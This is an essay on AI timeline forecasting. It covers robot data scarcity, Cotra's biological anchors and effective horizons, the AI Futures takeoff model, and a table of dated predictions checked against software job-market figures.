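In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel writes that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid within hours. AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended work with the same machines after millions of hours of demonstrations. Since the body is the same, if a person can make a robot tidy a kitchen, its motors and cameras are good enough and the missing part is the software. But the person brings decades of experience with cups and cupboards, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly anyone would learn without that experience.

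Developers can collect data faster by using more robots, because robots can share their recordings. Tesla's customers have supplied about 500 million hours of driving through ordinary use of their cars. Robots that each worked 2,000 hours a year would need 250,000 robot-years to record as much. A company might collect this data as Tesla did, by selling robots and learning from what they do, but it would first have to build robots useful enough to sell for simple jobs.

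Simulation has worked well for some physical tasks. Sony AI's robot Ace learned its rally play in simulation and beat seven of eight table tennis professionals in early 2026. A ball in flight is fairly easy to simulate, and Ace does one job in a carefully measured space. Folding a wet shirt involves contact and materials that are much harder to model, and a home robot would also encounter objects that were not in the simulation.

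### Cotra's biological anchors

Forecasters also have to decide how much slow feedback matters. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), which she describes as able to speed up economic growth about tenfold. Her main method starts from the size of the human brain and uses the formula

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

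F is the number of arithmetic operations the model does per subjective second, which is the amount of thinking a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon in subjective seconds. Epoch AI explains it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. The model needs K × P^α samples, where P is its number of parameters and K and α are constants.

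For a model that predicts the next word, the horizon might be about a second. For one that plans a research programme, it might be years. Cotra's central estimates were about 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. In a worked example she used 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, and with those values the two cases compare as follows:

| | One-second task | One-year task |
|---|---|---|
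| Horizon | 1 second | 31.5 million seconds |
| Samples | 650 trillion | 650 trillion |
| Training computation | 6.5 × 10³⁰ operations | 2 × 10³⁸ operations |

The one-year task needs about 32 million times as much computation because every sample contains a year of thinking. Cotra realised that this training would take far too long at human speed, so the model would have to run thousands of times faster. It could then spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem and get feedback after a few hours. But H measures the model's own thinking time. If the model had to wait a year for patients to recover, running it faster wouldn't bring the feedback any sooner, and the formula doesn't include that delay.

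Cotra thought long horizons might be necessary because transformative AI would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that evolution probably shaped over generations lasting months or years. She also suggested ways to avoid long horizons. A person can approve a good early step before its final result is known, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing her teeth. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Only a small part of a skill may need slow feedback. OpenAI's Dota system learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although she says a typical game lasts 20.

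One of her examples can now be partly tested. She estimated that training with a one-hour horizon, at a cost of about $200 million, might produce a model that masters new video games as quickly as people do. GPT-6 Astra has since learned the unfamiliar ARC games in fewer actions than most people. Its pretraining gave it feedback on every token, so short horizons can apparently produce at least some of this ability. But the ARC games are small, and the model's later training with rewards may have used longer horizons.

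### Why the forecast was too late

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this was about twenty years too late and attributes most of the error to algorithms. She expected better algorithms to make each unit of computation about 30% more useful every year, but the actual gain was about 200%. With growth in hardware and spending included, effective computing power rose 10.7-fold a year, not the 3.6-fold she expected. A trillion-fold increase takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

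The post also concludes that the choice of horizon made little difference, because Cotra averaged several estimates and the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. That is true of her average, but the choice would matter a lot to a forecaster who had to pick one horizon. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year adds about seven years to the forecast, even when effective computing power grows 10.7-fold a year.

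### What newer models measure instead

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, bases its forecast on a trend in what AI systems can do rather than on a comparison with brains. It uses measurements by METR, which rates tasks by how long they take people and records how long a task AI can handle. The group extends this trend to estimate when AI could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. In the model, progress after that point depends on the computing power available for experiments and on research taste (the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them). The model therefore represents waiting for evidence as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

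The model hardly treats data separately and assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland moved the median for full automation of coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because data might run short and the model might contain mistakes. Kokotajlo considers data efficiency and learning on the job two of the most plausible remaining limits, but thinks AI might reach human level in either within a few years.

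During 2026 the group added estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers and how much AI companies earn. It also began to account for the time needed to retrain a model before an improved algorithm takes effect, which made very fast progress less likely in its forecasts.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measurements into this model. With Kokotajlo's other settings, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the skills they didn't measure, such as choosing a problem, improve as fast as the ones they did. It also assumes that results from one graphics processor apply to the very large experiments that AI companies run.

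Both the original model and this variant are mainly about software research, where many experiments finish within hours or days. They translate progress in that research into general abilities only roughly. Even if they are right about when AI will automate AI research, they don't estimate how long a cancer trial will take afterwards.

### Dated predictions

Some forecasts on each side are specific enough to check.

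| Forecaster | Date | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI by about 2050 (median) |
| Amodei | 2024 | Powerful AI possibly as early as 2026, followed by 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years |
| Byrnes | 2025 | A new learning algorithm leads to superintelligence in "probably 5–25 years" |
| Bouchard | 2025 | Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of AGI by the end of 2032 |
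| Lifland | 2025 | Full automation of coding at a leading AI company by mid-2032 (median) |
| Patel | 2026 | More demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026 |

In 2022 Cotra brought her median forecast forward to 2040, and in early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both revisions are evidence of faster progress, though weaker evidence than an actual result would be.

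Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. Models have met one of Amodei's conditions for powerful AI by proving unsolved theorems. He also requires a system to surpass the most capable people at directing experiments and at tasks lasting weeks, and no model has clearly done that. His prediction about biology can't be tested until several years after a system meets his full definition.

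Patel's prediction is the easiest to follow year by year, and the early evidence is mixed. Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) reports that open engineering jobs at tech companies grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% over the past year. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, down from 239,000 at the 2022 peak. But openings for recruiters have risen by almost 300% since mid-2023, which Rachitsky thinks may be an early sign that engineering jobs will pick up. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 15% rise in American software listings, led by senior and AI-related jobs, and a 20% fall in employment among young developers.

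Patel didn't specify how to measure demand, and the choice of measure could decide the bet. Since January 2024, openings for engineers have risen by 44% while hires have fallen by 17%. Even hires are an imperfect measure, because they also fall when fewer engineers change jobs.
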